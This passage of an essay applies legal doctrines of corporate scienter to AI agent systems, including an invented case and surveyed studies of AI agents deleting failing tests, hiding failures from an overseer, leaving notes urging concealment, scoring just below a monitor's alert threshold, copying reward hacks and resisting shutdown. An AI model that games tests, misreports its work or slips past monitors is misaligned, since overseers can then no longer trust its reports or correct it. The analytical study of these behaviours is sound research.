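| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No director thinks the company should issue a false denial, but their procedure commits them to one. This is much closer to collective intent than anything in the original pump case, because the company has a method for forming aims and acts on the result.

A court would still not need collective scienter in this example. Directors A and B know that pumps are failing, and they can see the outcome of the vote. If they let the denial go out, they have approved a statement they know is false, which is enough under *Southland*. The example is also far-fetched, since boards don't normally vote on whether to lie. The original pump company had no procedure that connected the test results to the announcement.

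Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie considers the strongest, denies that actions can originate in a corporation. He says they originate in its members, who have conscious minds, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. But he accepts that a legal system can decide to treat a company as if it had intentions. A court still has to decide which employees' states of mind should count, and a theory of group minds doesn't settle that practical question.

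### Lies that no member tells

*Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) quotes Lackey's definition of a group lie. A group lies if it states something, believes that the statement is false, and intends to be deceptive in making it. A group can make a statement through an authorised spokesperson. It believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members (those with authority over the matter) believe it and their reasons fit together. The guards' reasons don't fit together, so on this account they have no group belief that somebody is planning an escape.

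Lackey ties a group's beliefs to its members' beliefs partly so that companies can't choose what they believe. On a rival account, a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. A tobacco company's board members, who all knew that smoking causes cancer, could then vote to accept that smoking is safe, and the company's reassurances would no longer be lies. Lackey gives groups more freedom over what they state because, as Dunn explains, people can authorise someone else to speak for them but not to believe for them, so a group can lie through a spokesperson who isn't lying.

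Roles matter on this account, but not for distributed knowledge. In *Critical Notice*, Ball imagines two companies whose staff have exactly the same beliefs, but the chief executive and a lowly employee in one have swapped roles in the other. The two companies may well believe different things, though D(G, F) would give the same result for both.

In the original pump case, whether the company believes that some pumps failed depends on who its operative members are. Hormio counts those who are responsible for the matter in question, as teachers are for teaching but not for school meals. If the testing staff have that role for test results, and most of them know about the failures, then the company believes that some pumps failed. Its press officer has also stated on its behalf that none did. That meets two of Lackey's three conditions, and the third is that the company intended to be deceptive.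 *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup 2022) goes further than Lackey and argues that some group knowledge exceeds anything the members know, but that would not show that the company had this intention either.

Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, presents what is probably the strongest case for a group lie that no member tells. A reporter asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill. She has authority to answer but no time to check, and she sincerely guesses that it is. Nearly all the directors know from confidential tests that crushing the pill makes an overdose more likely, but they don't learn of her answer until later. Hyska then adds an executive who kept the spokesperson uninformed and the directors unaware of what she would say, so that nobody could accuse the company of intending to deceive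 the public.

Lackey's definition makes it hard to call the answer a lie, though it seems wrong that this scheme should work. She leaves the nature of group intention to other philosophers, and on several of their accounts the company has no intention to deceive. Michael Bratman requires the participants themselves to intend the joint act, and Margaret Gilbert requires them to have openly committed to it. The directors did neither. On a theory like List and Pettit's, the company might have an intention because of how it operates as a whole. Hyska argues that Lackey can't easily adopt such a theory, because nobody can intend something on another person's behalf, just as nobody can believe something on their behalf.

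The best reply is that the intent is the executive's. He wanted the public to hear a false reassurance from someone who believed it, much like the executive in the structural scienter discussion who cut off the lawyers. Without him, the spokesperson's ignorance would be an accident, and it would be much less clear that anyone lied. The example gives good reason to hold the company responsible for his scheme. It is also a good objection to any rule limited to people who contributed to the statement. But it doesn't show that a company can intend to deceive when nobody in it does.

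If the directors later hear the answer and don't correct it, they are responsible for that choice, and the *Omnicare* rule would apply to them. Hyska points out that each director might wrongly think the others hadn't seen the tests. The company might then fail to realise that it had contradicted its own belief, even though every director knew the answer was false.

Hormio proposes a way to tell group lies from honest mistakes without first settling what a group intention is. An expert organisation's honest statement must fit what the organisation knows, or what the relevant part of it believes, unless the organisation gives a coherent reason for the change. The organisation must also have formed its position in good faith. Hormio's real example is the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said in 2019 that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's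 scientists had written otherwise for years. Hormio thinks the organisation may be lying in such a case even if its spokesperson is sincere.

The pump company's announcement fails the first part of this test because it contradicted the testing department's results and nobody explained why. But a company whose departments don't talk to each other would also fail, so only the good-faith requirement could distinguish a lie from a breakdown in communication.

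## The court rules applied to an AI system with several parts

In an invented example, a software company uses an agent system to repair its billing program and asks the system whether the repaired program passes all 400 of its tests. An orchestrator divides up the work. A sub-agent, the tester, runs the tests, and another instance, the writer, reports to the engineer who oversees the job. A monitor reads the system's actions, scores each run from 0 to 100 for suspicious behaviour, and alerts the engineer if the score reaches 70.

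The tester removes 12 failing tests and runs the other 388, which all pass. The writer sees only a short summary that mentions no failures, and tells the engineer that all 400 tests passed. The monitor scores the run 68, so the engineer gets no alert and approves the program.

Whether the system deceived her depends largely on why the writer never learned about the 12 tests. There are four possible causes:

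- Trimmed summary: The tester thought the 12 tests covered a feature that the company had dropped, and explained this at the end of its summary. The scaffolding cut the summary to 200 words, and the explanation was lost.
- Orchestrator's instruction: The orchestrator saw the failures and told the tester to keep them from the writer.
- Memory note: Weeks earlier, on another job, an instance had saved a note saying that overseers send back reports with failures, so it is best to remove failing tests and not mention them. The tester read the note and followed it.
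- Monitor's record: The tester ran a command that it thought would delete duplicate tests. The command deleted every test that had failed in an earlier automatic run, and only the monitor had received the results of that run.

### What takes the place of intent

Two questions can work as a substitute for an instance's intent: whether the truth was in its context, and whether it acted so that the overseer would believe something else. An instance that ignored an obvious warning in its context can be treated as the equivalent of a reckless employee.

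Other definitions would treat the writer differently. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, covers goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation. It requires a gap between what the agent expresses and either the information available to it or the state of its environment. In one of its examples, an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool has reported that the file doesn't exist, so both gaps are present. The writer's report matched the information it had but not the state of the tests. If the second gap is enough, an instance that honestly passes on a bad summary could be called deceptive, because it is pursuing a goal when it writes the report. The substitute above uses only the first gap.

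The instances' roles match those in the court decisions fairly easily. The writer is the speaker, and the tester furnished information for the statement. The orchestrator ordered the statement and is the closest thing to a senior manager. The monitor resembles the head of internal audit in *Omnicare*, whom the Sixth Circuit considered "potentially" a high managerial agent.

### Four causes and five approaches

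When the scaffolding trimmed the summary, no instance tried to mislead anyone. The tester disclosed what it had done, and the writer reported what it was told. Under the respondeat superior approach, there is therefore no deception. There is also none under the high managerial agent approach, because the orchestrator saw the same trimmed text as the writer. Under collective scienter there is deception, because that approach combines the tester's knowledge with the writer's statement. That seems harsh, since the only instance that knew the truth had tried to pass it on.

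The result could depend on where the text was trimmed. If the summary had broken off after "I deleted 12 tests because", the writer would have had a plain warning, and reporting 400 passes anyway would look reckless.

Under the structural approach, a court would ask who set the 200-word limit and why. A developer who set it to save money was at worst negligent, but one who kept it after users complained that reports left out failures may have been reckless about every report the system wrote. That would be a finding about a person, though, and it makes sense only if the developer and the overseer work for different companies, because a company that shortens its own reports hasn't deceived itself.

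The orchestrator's instruction is the easiest case. The orchestrator knew about the failures, ordered the report and made sure the writer wouldn't know about them. The tester then supplied a misleading summary. Both are on *Southland*'s list of people whose state of mind counts, and only a rule limited to the speaker would exclude them. The structural approach can even apply inside the system here, because the orchestrator decided what each instance would see. It acted much like an executive who keeps bad news from her colleagues so that they can praise a product in good faith.

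The instruction could still have an innocent explanation. An orchestrator might keep long failure logs out of the writer's context to save space, while planning to send the engineer a separate list. An investigator would need to check the logs for any sign of that plan.

With the memory note, the intent may be split over time. The instance that wrote the note wanted overseers not to hear about failures, but it knew nothing about these 12, while the tester did. If the tester's written reasoning shows that it understood what the note was for, it had the whole intent and furnished a misleading summary, which is enough under *Southland*. But it might have read the note as a house rule about how to write summaries. In that case, no single instance had both the purpose and the facts.

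Collective scienter would combine the purpose with the facts. This is easier to defend than pooling in the case of the trimmed summary, because the instance that wrote the note did want overseers to be misled. The innocent-agent doctrine, which Mukherjee and Chang draw on for their own framework, may be a better legal comparison. Under it, someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person is guilty of the crime. The doctrine applies to a single mind with a purpose, which here is the instance that wrote the note.

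When only the monitor had the correct information, the other three parts could not have concealed it. The monitor did not contribute to the report, so there is no deception under the respondeat superior approach. That would change if the monitor had to clear each report before its release, because the monitor would then have approved the statement.

Under the high managerial agent approach, I'm not convinced by the argument that the monitor was a senior part of the system and tolerated a false report. Unlike a manager who chooses to say nothing, the monitor had no way to send an alert at 68. The person who set the threshold at 70 made that choice. She was hiding runs with deleted tests from the engineer if she picked 70 because she knew they usually scored 68, but not if she picked it to avoid too many false alarms. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the other side in a lawsuit can demand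 a system's internal risk scores, so the 68 could become evidence against her.

The anonymous fraudster approach matters less for an agent system whose operator kept complete logs. Erickson notes that investors can imagine an insider whom every knowing employee tipped off, and that the case would probably settle before they had to identify him. Logs would show whether any instance had received all of that information. Without logs, an investigator would have to infer this, and 12 missing tests out of 400 are much easier to explain as an accident than a million missing cars.

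With full logs, the five approaches give these answers to the question of whether the system deceived the engineer:

| Approach | Trimmed summary | Orchestrator's instruction | Memory note | Monitor's record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondeat superior | No | Yes | Yes, if the tester understood the note's purpose | No, unless the monitor cleared the report |
| Anonymous fraudster | No | Yes | Yes, if the tester understood the note's purpose | No, unless the monitor cleared the report |
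| High managerial agent | No | Yes | Yes, if the tester understood the note's purpose | Doubtful |
| Collective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the monitor is part of the system |
| Structural | Only if the developer kept the limit after a warning | Yes | Only if the developer knew that instances left such notes | Only if someone set the threshold to avoid alerts |

Collective scienter gives nearly the same result in every column, so it can't show whether a failure went unreported because of a word limit or because the orchestrator hid it. An engineer deciding whether to trust the system again needs to know which it was, because a word limit is easy to change, but an orchestrator that hides failures may hide something else later.

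### How far instances resemble employees

The table treats each instance as an employee, but some of the courts' reasoning depends on how people behave in offices. Erickson reports that in 2016 the Fifth Circuit decided it would sometimes consider what a senior officer knew even if investors couldn't link him to the false statement. The court might do this if the company was small, because executives at small companies are more likely to know about daily operations. An agent system with four parts is smaller than any listed company, but its instances don't overhear each other as coworkers do, so an instance's position in the system is poor evidence of what information it had.

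Courts also look for motives, such as a bonus or a planned sale of shares. The tester has no salary or career, and it won't be around when someone discovers the missing tests. Any reason it had for hiding them came from its training and from the text in its context. Investigators would therefore have to ask whether the developer had trained the model in a way that rewarded clean reports.

If three testers in a human office each deleted their failing tests on the same day, an investigator would suspect that they had agreed to do it. Three instances of one model might do the same without communicating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that shared training data, similar designs or a common environment can make agents appear to be coordinating. So identical behaviour by several instances is weak evidence that they planned it together, though it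 may reveal a good deal about the model.

The biggest advantage of instances is that an investigator can run them again. *Trilemma* (2026) does this in a scenario where AI agents act for different employees. In the main version, the agents had to infer from an employee's private messages that she wanted to avoid one of two options. In a second version, the only change was that an employee called Alice told her agent directly what she wanted. The rates of deception barely changed, so the deception doesn't seem to have depended on the agents having to infer the goal. However, only Alice's agents received the new instruction, so the overall rates would have shown only half of any effect.

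An investigator could test the orchestrator's instruction in the same way, by running the system a hundred times with it and a hundred times without it. If the tester hid the failures in 90 of the runs with the instruction and 5 of the runs without it, the instruction would be the likely cause. If it hid them about equally often in both, the instruction mattered much less than it appears to in the logs.

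Reruns show what similar instances tend to do, which is not quite the same as why one instance acted as it did. The model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Trilemma*, agents that suspected a test were no more or less likely to deceive, but that result comes from 140 agents in a single scenario.

Logs are more reliable than an employee's memory of what she read, but they don't establish what an instance intended. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that agents built on language models have no separate record of belief or intent, and that the same words can come from different hidden intents. If the tester wrote "the test suite is clean", it might have been concealing the failures or saying that the test files were well organized.

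Researchers can also look inside the model, which no court can do with an employee. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that, well before the decisive act, agents' internal states differ between runs that turn out honest and runs that turn out deceptive. Changing those states also made the agents behave more honestly. Evidence like this could help show whether the tester was heading towards concealment when it first read the memory note.

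A method for detecting deception must be checked against cases where the answer is known, and those are hard to find. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), several combinations of beliefs and goals may explain a model's behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which one it has. The most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the agent says it believes. A tester that deletes tests because they fail and then reports that nothing failed provides such evidence, but the writer doesn't, because nothing it did contradicted its report.

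### Many people, or one person at many desks

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the copies are one agent or many, since someone has to work out which AI did what before holding anyone responsible.

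Philosophers disagree about how to count the individuals in an AI system. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers. One is the model, but a model doesn't change during a conversation. Another is the copy running on particular hardware, but a provider may send successive messages in one conversation to different servers. Chalmers proposes the thread, a series of running copies in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. Counting by threads would make the orchestrator, tester and writer three individuals, because none of them takes over another's conversation, and the results in the table would still hold.

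Suppose instead that the system's parts are one person who moves between desks and can't remember at one desk what she did at another. In the trimmed summary example, she left herself an explanation and someone removed it. She knew the truth at the first desk, but a person who honestly forgets something isn't lying when she later gets it wrong. So even on this view, it doesn't follow that the system deceived the engineer.

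If the instances are one person, then in the case of the orchestrator's instruction, she arranged for her later self not to know. That was deception, as the table already showed. The answer really changes only in the case where the tester took the memory note for a house rule. If the instances are separate people, none of them had the whole intent. But if they are one person, she formed a purpose weeks ago and wrote it down so that she would act on it after forgetting it, and it seems fair to say that she deceived the engineer.

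A problem with treating instances as one person because they share weights is that the monitor would be that person too if it ran on the same model, and so would every copy working for other customers. Asking the model doesn't help much either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes versions of a model that researchers trained to identify with different things, including their weights, a goal or a single instance. The researchers told each version about an identical deployment elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was itself. If developers can train a model to give either answer, its answer is poor evidence of how many agents there are.

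Arbel and colleagues would count AI systems by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what either does. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her, so the law has to treat the twins as separate. But if each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will happily take the blame while Betty carries on, and the law has to treat them as one. Some evidence suggests that AI models care about copies of themselves. In an experiment that Arbel and colleagues cite, models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy.

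By this method, an orchestrator and a tester that share the goal of hiding the failures are one agent, and the writer is its unwitting messenger. This description is sensible, but an investigator can reach it only after deciding that the orchestrator and tester had that goal. The method can therefore help an investigator decide which instances to hold responsible for a deception, but it can't show that a deception occurred.

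### Where the system ends

If only the monitor had accurate information about the failures, the result under collective scienter depends on whether the monitor belongs to the system or to the overseer. If it belongs to the system, the system knew about the failures and reported something else. If it belongs to the overseer, by the same reasoning she knew about them, so it is hard to say that the system deceived her.

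Neither answer fits what happened. The engineer believed something false, and a score in a file she never opened did not correct that belief. But anyone who pools the information in the system's parts should also pool the information on the overseer's side. Collective scienter then gives opposite results depending on where someone draws the line, even though the system's parts behave the same way in both cases.

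The best solution is to ask whether the monitor's information affected the report. It didn't, because neither the writer nor the tester received that information. The system therefore didn't use it to deceive anyone, whichever side the monitor belongs to. The answer would be different if the orchestrator had read the monitor's record before asking for the report.

The boundary matters less to the separate question of whether the company knew, because the company may run both the system and the monitor. Perrier would count software under a firm's control as contributing to what the firm knows. In one of his examples, a medical device maker has a reliable program that checks whether fewer than 0.05 percent of its devices fail. If the program reports a failure rate of 0.1 percent, Perrier says, the company has actual knowledge of a possible defect, and ignoring it would be reckless.

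The case against the billing company is weaker because its monitor never sent anyone a result. A score of 68 may also be weak evidence. If only 5 in 100 runs with that score contain a real problem, the score is a reason to investigate but falls well short of knowledge. However, the monitor's record did list the deleted tests, so a manager who had seen that list and ignored it would face a strong case.

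The boundary matters more when a vendor runs the monitor on its own servers. The vendor then holds the monitor's records, while its customer has only the false report. After something goes wrong, each will want to set the boundary wherever it helps them. They could avoid this dispute with a contract that says who receives the monitor's records, who can change its threshold, and when a score counts as notice to the customer.

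Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property and be sued, and it would act in law only when an AI used its secure digital certificate. This would make it clear who spoke for the corporation, but not what the corporation knew, because a tester without a certificate could still be the only instance that had seen the failures. Courts would still have to choose among the same approaches to scienter.

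### When an agent works against the company

Agency law has long dealt with a similar problem, in which the person who knows the truth is hiding it from the company. Under the adverse interest exception, courts don't impute an employee's knowledge to the company if he was acting against it and solely for his own purposes or someone else's. For example, courts don't treat a company as knowing that an employee stole from it merely because the employee knew.

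The exception is narrow. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction last updated in August 2026, quotes a decision that requires the agent to "completely abandon the principal's interests". The instruction also lists three situations in which jurors may still hold the company liable for something the agent did within his authority:

- The plaintiff dealt with the agent in good faith and had no reason to know that he was working against the company.
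- The company approved what the agent did or knowingly benefited from it.
- The agent was the company's only representative or the officer in charge.

The first of these decided *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation* (McKeown, 2015). ChinaCast ran colleges and online courses in China and had raised $48 million by selling shares in the United States. In March 2011 it disclosed that its auditor, Deloitte, had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls. According to the complaint, its founder and chief executive, Ron Chan, moved $120 million of the company's money to accounts that he and his allies controlled between June 2011 and April 2012. He also pledged $37 million of its assets for loans unrelated to its business, while assuring investors that the company was financially healthy.

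Nobody disputed that Chan had scienter, but the trial judge dismissed the investors' claim against ChinaCast because Chan had been stealing from the company and nothing he did had benefited it. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Chan had apparent authority, meaning outsiders reasonably believed he spoke for the company because of the position it had given him. Judge McKeown held that the adverse interest exception doesn't protect a company from innocent outsiders who relied on someone with that authority.

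She reasoned that the company had chosen Chan and put him in a position of trust, so it was fairer for the company to bear the loss than for strangers to bear it. She added that making the company liable would encourage boards to watch their senior officers. The complaint alleged that ChinaCast's board had "turned a blind eye" to Deloitte's warning, and most of the money disappeared after the warning.

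Willamette Law Online's *In re ChinaCast Educ. Corp. Sec. Litig* (2015) summarises the rule as applying generally when an innocent third party relies on an agent's apparent authority. Honest investors are always innocent third parties, so the exception will rarely help a company in a securities suit. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation*, says the decision effectively eliminated the exception as a defence to "fraud-on-the-market" claims, in which investors rely on a market price distorted by false statements.

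*ChinaCast* is compatible with Posner's view that a junior employee's lie to cover up his own embezzlement doesn't give the company scienter, because Chan spoke to investors for the company and Posner's embezzler didn't. *ChinaCast* also doesn't support pooling, since Chan both knew the truth and made the false statements.

### A company misled by its own AI

Suppose the orchestrator hides the failures, and the software company tells its investors that the billing program passed every test. The program then overcharges thousands of customers, and the company's shares fall.

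If the company sued the vendor that sold it the agent system, the vendor could reply that the company's own system contained the truth about the failures, so the company knew about them. Auditors have used a similar argument when companies sued them for missing a fraud by senior managers. If the system were legally the company's agent, the company's obvious answer would be the adverse interest exception, because it would be absurd to say that the company knew what its agent was hiding from it.

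However, the exception might not apply. An orchestrator that hides failures so that the engineer will accept the work is still doing the company's work, although badly, so it hasn't completely abandoned the company's interests as a thief has. A system that hid the failures while secretly copying itself to an outside server would be closer to Chan.

A simpler answer for the company is that the system isn't its agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, which rules out software. Imputation therefore doesn't make the system's contents the company's knowledge, so the company doesn't need an exception.

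Investors who sue the company face the opposite problem, because they must find someone with scienter. *ChinaCast* would only stop the company from defending itself by showing that its AI had worked against it. Chan knew that he was lying, but nobody at the software company knew that the report was false, and the engineer who passed it on had been misled herself. Even collective scienter wouldn't help the investors if it pooled only what employees knew, because no employee knew about the 12 tests. A court would also have to pool what the software contained.

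The investors would do better to look for warnings. If the vendor had sent the company a monthly list of every run that scored above 60, and managers had kept publishing the system's results without opening the lists, the lists would resemble Deloitte's warning to ChinaCast. Ignoring them could show that the managers were reckless, but it might not be enough by itself. The trial judge dismissed the claims against ChinaCast's independent directors for lack of scienter, even though they had allegedly ignored warning signs, and the investors didn't appeal that ruling.

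McKeown's argument about who should bear the loss applies quite well to AI, because the company chose the system and could check its work, while investors could do neither. But this is equally true when the error is accidental, such as when the system loses the end of a summary. The argument therefore supports making companies pay for their systems' errors in general, and gives no particular reason to call those errors fraud.

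The company would be in a weaker position if it let the system publish test results on its website without anyone checking them. Investors would reasonably take those results as the company's own statements, as ChinaCast's investors did with Chan's. If a court also accepted Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional, the company would have little defence under *ChinaCast*. Otherwise, the investors could show that the system spoke for the company, but they would still have to show that a person meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth.

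## Experiments on AI agent teams and on people who judge them

Anyone who investigates a false report from an agent system has to weigh an innocent explanation against a guilty one, much as a judge must when applying the *Tellabs* test to a complaint. It helps to know how often teams lose information when nobody is trying to hide it. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1980s with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group chooses between options and each member has some facts the others lack. Suppose three buyers are choosing between two valve suppliers. All three know the first supplier is cheaper, and each has heard about a different fault in its valves. Each buyer alone would choose the cheaper supplier, but if they shared what they had heard, they would choose the other one.

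People in groups are bad at pooling what each of them knows. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which found that groups talked much more about facts that every member had than about facts that only one member had. They were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact from the start.

Li, Naito and Shirado adapted the method to language models in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. Each agent gets the shared facts and a private clue, and the agents discuss them before they decide. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares a team's accuracy after discussion with the accuracy of a single agent that has all the facts. If the single agent succeeds and the team fails, the problem lies in how the agents shared the facts. According to *Consilience*, teams of language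 models repeat many of the failures of human groups, and adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better results.

In the notation of the formal models, a hidden-profile task starts with D(G, F) true and K(i, F) false for every member, and tests whether the group achieves fact discovery. Facts can stay scattered even when the agents share a goal and can talk freely, so scattered facts are not by themselves a sign that somebody kept them apart. These tasks don't give an error rate for ordinary work, because researchers design them so that nobody can succeed without pooling facts.

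*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways in which teams go wrong when each agent has private information. A lead agent may never contact another agent that has the information it needs. An agent may also treat another's account of the evidence as the evidence itself, as the writer in the billing example did with the tester's summary. The hardest item for a theory of scienter to handle is the "undrawn conclusion", where an agent has every premise of a contradiction in its own record but never draws the conclusion. In the billing example, the substitute for intent was whether the truth was in an instance's context. If an instance can have every premise in its context without drawing the conclusion, an investigator needs some evidence that it did draw the conclusion before treating it as knowing the result.

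Teams also discard right answers. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which at least one agent was right on 95.5 percent of the questions but the orchestrated team was right on only 87.4 percent. Some of that gap is probably unavoidable, because the questions are multiple-choice, so an agent can be right by luck, and the team isn't told which answer is correct when agents disagree. A company with one report of failing pumps and a dozen reports of successful tests has much the same problem deciding which to believe.

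### What final reports leave out

An orchestrator sometimes answers before all of its sub-agents have returned results. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system running on GPT-5 sent out 9,016 sub-agent tasks while answering questions that required web research. About 13 percent of the tasks returned nothing before the orchestrator gave its final answer. Of these, 634 had ended in an error, 498 were still running, and no sub-agent had picked up the other 35. About 91 percent of the errors came from networks and outside services, most often a gateway that couldn't authenticate with another server. Only 32 tasks failed because of a problem on the agents' side. An answer that sounds complete when results are missing can mislead people, but here the results were usually missing for ordinary technical reasons.

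*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examines whether AI agents report damage they have caused. Agents damaged a database in 739 trials, and an automatic scorer found no usable account of the damage in 172 of them. The researchers read the 49 written reports that the scorer had faulted and found that 23 were accurate. That left 149 trials, or 20.2 percent, without a usable account. In 123 of those the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its limit on turns. Of the 616 written reports, at least 26, or 4.2 percent, missed or denied the change.

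The 26 wrong reports matter most here, because an overseer who receives no report at least knows that something is missing. But the 4.2 percent rate covers wrong reports of every kind. The researchers did not establish why each one was wrong, so a few of the 26 could have been deliberate.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' own reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and finds that the average report mentioned only 9.4 percent of the session's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a report could hardly have covered everything. The omission rate was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. If agents were systematically leaving out their mistakes, one might expect a bigger difference. However, the measure counts every action equally, so it would barely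 change if a report left out the one action that mattered.

None of these studies measures exactly what happened in the billing example, where one instance recorded a failure and another left it out of the final report. Their figures are still a reason not to infer too much from a single false report. Suppose that 4 percent of a system's reports on failed jobs are wrong by accident, and that the system deliberately hides the failure in another 0.5 percent. Then 1,000 failed jobs would produce 40 accidental false reports and 5 deliberate ones, so a false report would be eight times as likely to be accidental as deliberate. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as an instruction to keep failures quiet or a long run of errors that always make the work look better.

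### How cheating spreads between agents

A run of similar errors could also mean that agents are learning misconduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording their design, sample size and predictions before running them.

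The total of 20,111 agents includes more than 9,000 from one experiment, in which Vaid counted the same 2,292 agents once in each of four rounds. Vaid used six commercial models, but OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna accounts for 16,129 of the total and was the only model in the first 14 experiments. The others were OpenAI's gpt-4.1, gpt-5.4, gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-5.6-terra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Each agent got a programming problem with visible tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code specifically for the test inputs, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's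 input.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each teammate's code from the previous round. The system automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round the record was empty, but 133 of 408 agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents when Vaid removed it from the team instructions.

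After a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and then an agent and its teammates would both tend to cheat on them. The better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid planted the record and chose what each agent would see. In one of these, the share of agents that cheated depended on the number of accepted cheats in the record:

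| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The tendency to copy cheats therefore seems to vary between versions and settings, and no company's models reliably avoid it.

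Rejecting a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted it.

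Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Where the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent after three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Differences between problems could explain part of that gap, because Vaid controlled only where the planted agents were. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

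### What copying says about shared intent

These results support collective scienter less than they appear to. An agent that copies a cheat has the rule against it in its instructions and writes the forbidden code itself. If that is enough for intent, each cheating agent has the full intent on its own, and an investigator can apply the respondeat superior approach to each one. Even when cheating spreads to many agents, the investigator does not need to combine what several innocent agents knew and did to establish intent.

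It also doesn't show that the agents agreed on anything. They read a file and acted alike, and 30 of 68 agents cheated even with no teammate to copy. When the cheating agent posted a chat message endorsing its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. This fits the earlier point that identical behaviour by several instances is weak evidence of a plan.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. First, an "accepted" label may work as permission. Agents often cited it in their written reasoning, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Second, the record may show agents how to pass a test that every correct solution fails, which would explain why so many copied a cheat that the system had rejected. Both are probably right to some extent, but they have different implications for intent. An agent that only lacked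 a method was willing to cheat all along. An agent that took the label as permission resembles an employee who knows the written policy but sees managers reward people for breaking it. Such an employee isn't innocent, but much of the blame belongs to the managers.

Vaid looked inside one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that it treated cheating as permitted. A probe, a simple detector trained on the model's internal activity, scored an agent working alone at 0 and an agent explicitly told that cheating was allowed at 1. Agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the result only modestly supports the permission explanation.

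Cheating on a test is also different from deceiving an overseer. Vaid's definition of cheating depends on the code an agent submitted, which was in a record the whole team could read. An agent that special-cased a test and explained this in its submission note would still count as a cheat. The experiments therefore do not show whether agents that copy a cheat would then lie about it.

They do bear on the memory note in the billing example, where an instance told later ones to hide failures. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Ordinary notes therefore passed little of the habit to the new agent, so an explicit note about hiding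 failures is more significant if an investigator finds one.

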